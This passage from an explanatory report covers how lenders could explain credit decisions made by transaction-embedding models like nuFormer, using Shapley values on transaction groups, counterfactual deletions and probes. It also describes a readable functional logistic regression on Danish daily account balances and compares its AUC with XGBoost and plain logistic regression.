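|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fee | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Salary | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Groceries | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The fee has the largest first number and the salary has the largest second number, so they account for the whole score of 0.3. This division is exact, but it doesn't show what would happen without the fee. The groceries would then supply the largest first number, 0.3, and the score would fall by 0.75 instead of 1.2. *TRACK* cautions that the division describes the computation and is not a rationale that an investigator has confirmed. nuFormer's score has no such exact division, because its attention layers have already mixed the transactions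 by the time they reach the last token.

A lender with a model like nuFormer could instead sort transactions into groups that people recognise, such as salary, rent, bank fees and gambling, and calculate a Shapley value for each group. Ten groups have 1,024 combinations, few enough to run the model on all of them. Nubank scores more than 100 million customers in about five hours on 60 graphics processors, or roughly 0.01 seconds of one processor's time per customer. At that speed, 1,024 runs for one customer would take one processor about 11 seconds, which would be acceptable if the lender did this only for people it refused.

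Grouping would also reveal some uncomfortable factors. If "medical spending" came first on the list, the lender would have to put it in the notice or stop using it. But someone has to choose the groups, and a poor choice can hide the pattern that mattered, such as when a single "salary" group includes both late and regular payments.

To check a proposed reason, the lender can build a counterfactual history, which is a copy of the customer's transactions with something changed, and score it. Suppose a refused customer has a risk score of 1.2, the cut-off is 1, and deleting four overdraft fees lowers the score to 0.7. The deletion also makes room for four older transactions in the model's input, and when the lender keeps those out, the score is 0.9. The fees therefore account for 0.3 of the drop and the older transactions for the other 0.2. The lender also has to recalculate every named attribute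 that includes the fees, or the model's inputs will contradict each other.

Revolut has tested deletion on a large scale, but to check reliability rather than to explain decisions. It removed the most recent events, which may not have reached the model by the time it scores someone, and neither measure of credit scoring performance fell by more than 0.9%. This is reassuring about the average customer, but the score of someone whose salary had just arrived could still change a lot.

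A lender could also train probes on the embedding to detect properties it can name, such as irregular income, and then test whether changing those properties changes the score. A failed probe doesn't always mean a property is unimportant. When Revolut used a linear model on PRAGMA's embeddings to detect money laundering, the model did 47.1% worse than the company's existing system. The researchers think this is partly because money laundering involves links between accounts, while PRAGMA processes one customer at a time.

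### A readable model of daily balances

A lender can use detailed account histories without an embedding. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) extends logistic regression to daily data from Nykredit, a Danish bank that employs Brunholm. The data contain the type, balance and credit limit of each of a borrower's accounts at the end of every banking day. The researchers use these records to calculate familiar measures, such as available funds (the balance plus the credit limit).

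Daily figures can reveal risks that monthly ones miss. One borrower in the data looked financially healthy at the end of each month, just after payday. But fixed expenses took much of the salary on the first banking day of the next month, leaving little for emergencies, and the borrower defaulted within a year.

Instead of a single weight for each input, the functional version has a weight for every moment in the borrower's recent history and adds up the results:

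score = α + ∫β₁(*s*)*X*₁(*s*) d*s* + ∫β₂(*s*)*X*₂(*s*) d*s* + ∫β₃(*s*)*X*₃(*s*) d*s*

Each *X* is the path of one measure over time, and each β is a curve of weights. The final model uses available funds over three months, relative overdraft (the overdraft as a share of the credit limit) over twelve, and gearing (the credit limit divided by available funds) over nine. Because months have between 19 and 23 banking days, the researchers stretch each one to the same length so that different borrowers' paydays line up.

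The curve for available funds is positive at the start of the three months and increasingly negative towards the end. If, for example, the weight is 0.01 per thousand kroner at the start, −0.03 at the end and zero in between, a borrower whose funds rose from 10,000 to 30,000 kroner gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A borrower whose funds fell from 50,000 to 30,000 gets 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The higher value means more risk, although both borrowers now have the same amount. The model has learned to assign more risk when funds shrink, and a validator can see this on a graph of the curve.

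The researchers compared the model with logistic regression and boosted trees, using borrowers from the same period as the training data and borrowers from 2021 to 2024.

| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Functional model, daily figures | 0.8996 | 0.8901 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), month-end figures | 0.8940 | 0.8852 |
| Functional model, month-end figures | 0.8920 | – |
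| Logistic regression, month-end figures | 0.8902 | 0.8823 |

The daily model was significantly better than logistic regression in both periods, but its lead over XGBoost could be due to chance. Most of its gain over logistic regression came from the daily figures, since the same method with month-end figures did little better than logistic regression. XGBoost was given only month-end figures and their averages, so the test doesn't show that a readable model would match boosted trees if both had daily data. The daily model's relative gain over logistic regression was about 1.1%, close to nuFormer's 1.25%, but nuFormer's gain was over boosted trees that already had 291 attributes.

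With only three measures, a lender could calculate how much each one added to a borrower's score and compare it with the average for people who only just passed, as the CFPB suggests for scorecards. Some of the resulting reasons would still be hard to explain to borrowers. If a borrower receives a bonus and spends it within the month, their risk score initially falls. Two or three months later, the same bonus raises the score, because it now falls where the curve is positive. The lender could fairly summarise this as "falling available funds", but the borrower might not see why a bonus would ever raise their risk score.

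The model only works for people who have had a loan with the bank for at least 12 months, so a lender couldn't use it to decide on a new customer's application. It also doesn't use merchants or transaction descriptions, which removes the most direct traces of health and religion, but also whatever those fields reveal about risk. Brunholm and colleagues did not compare their model with a neural network, so any loss of accuracy is unknown, though Revolut's results with text suggest that it could be considerable.
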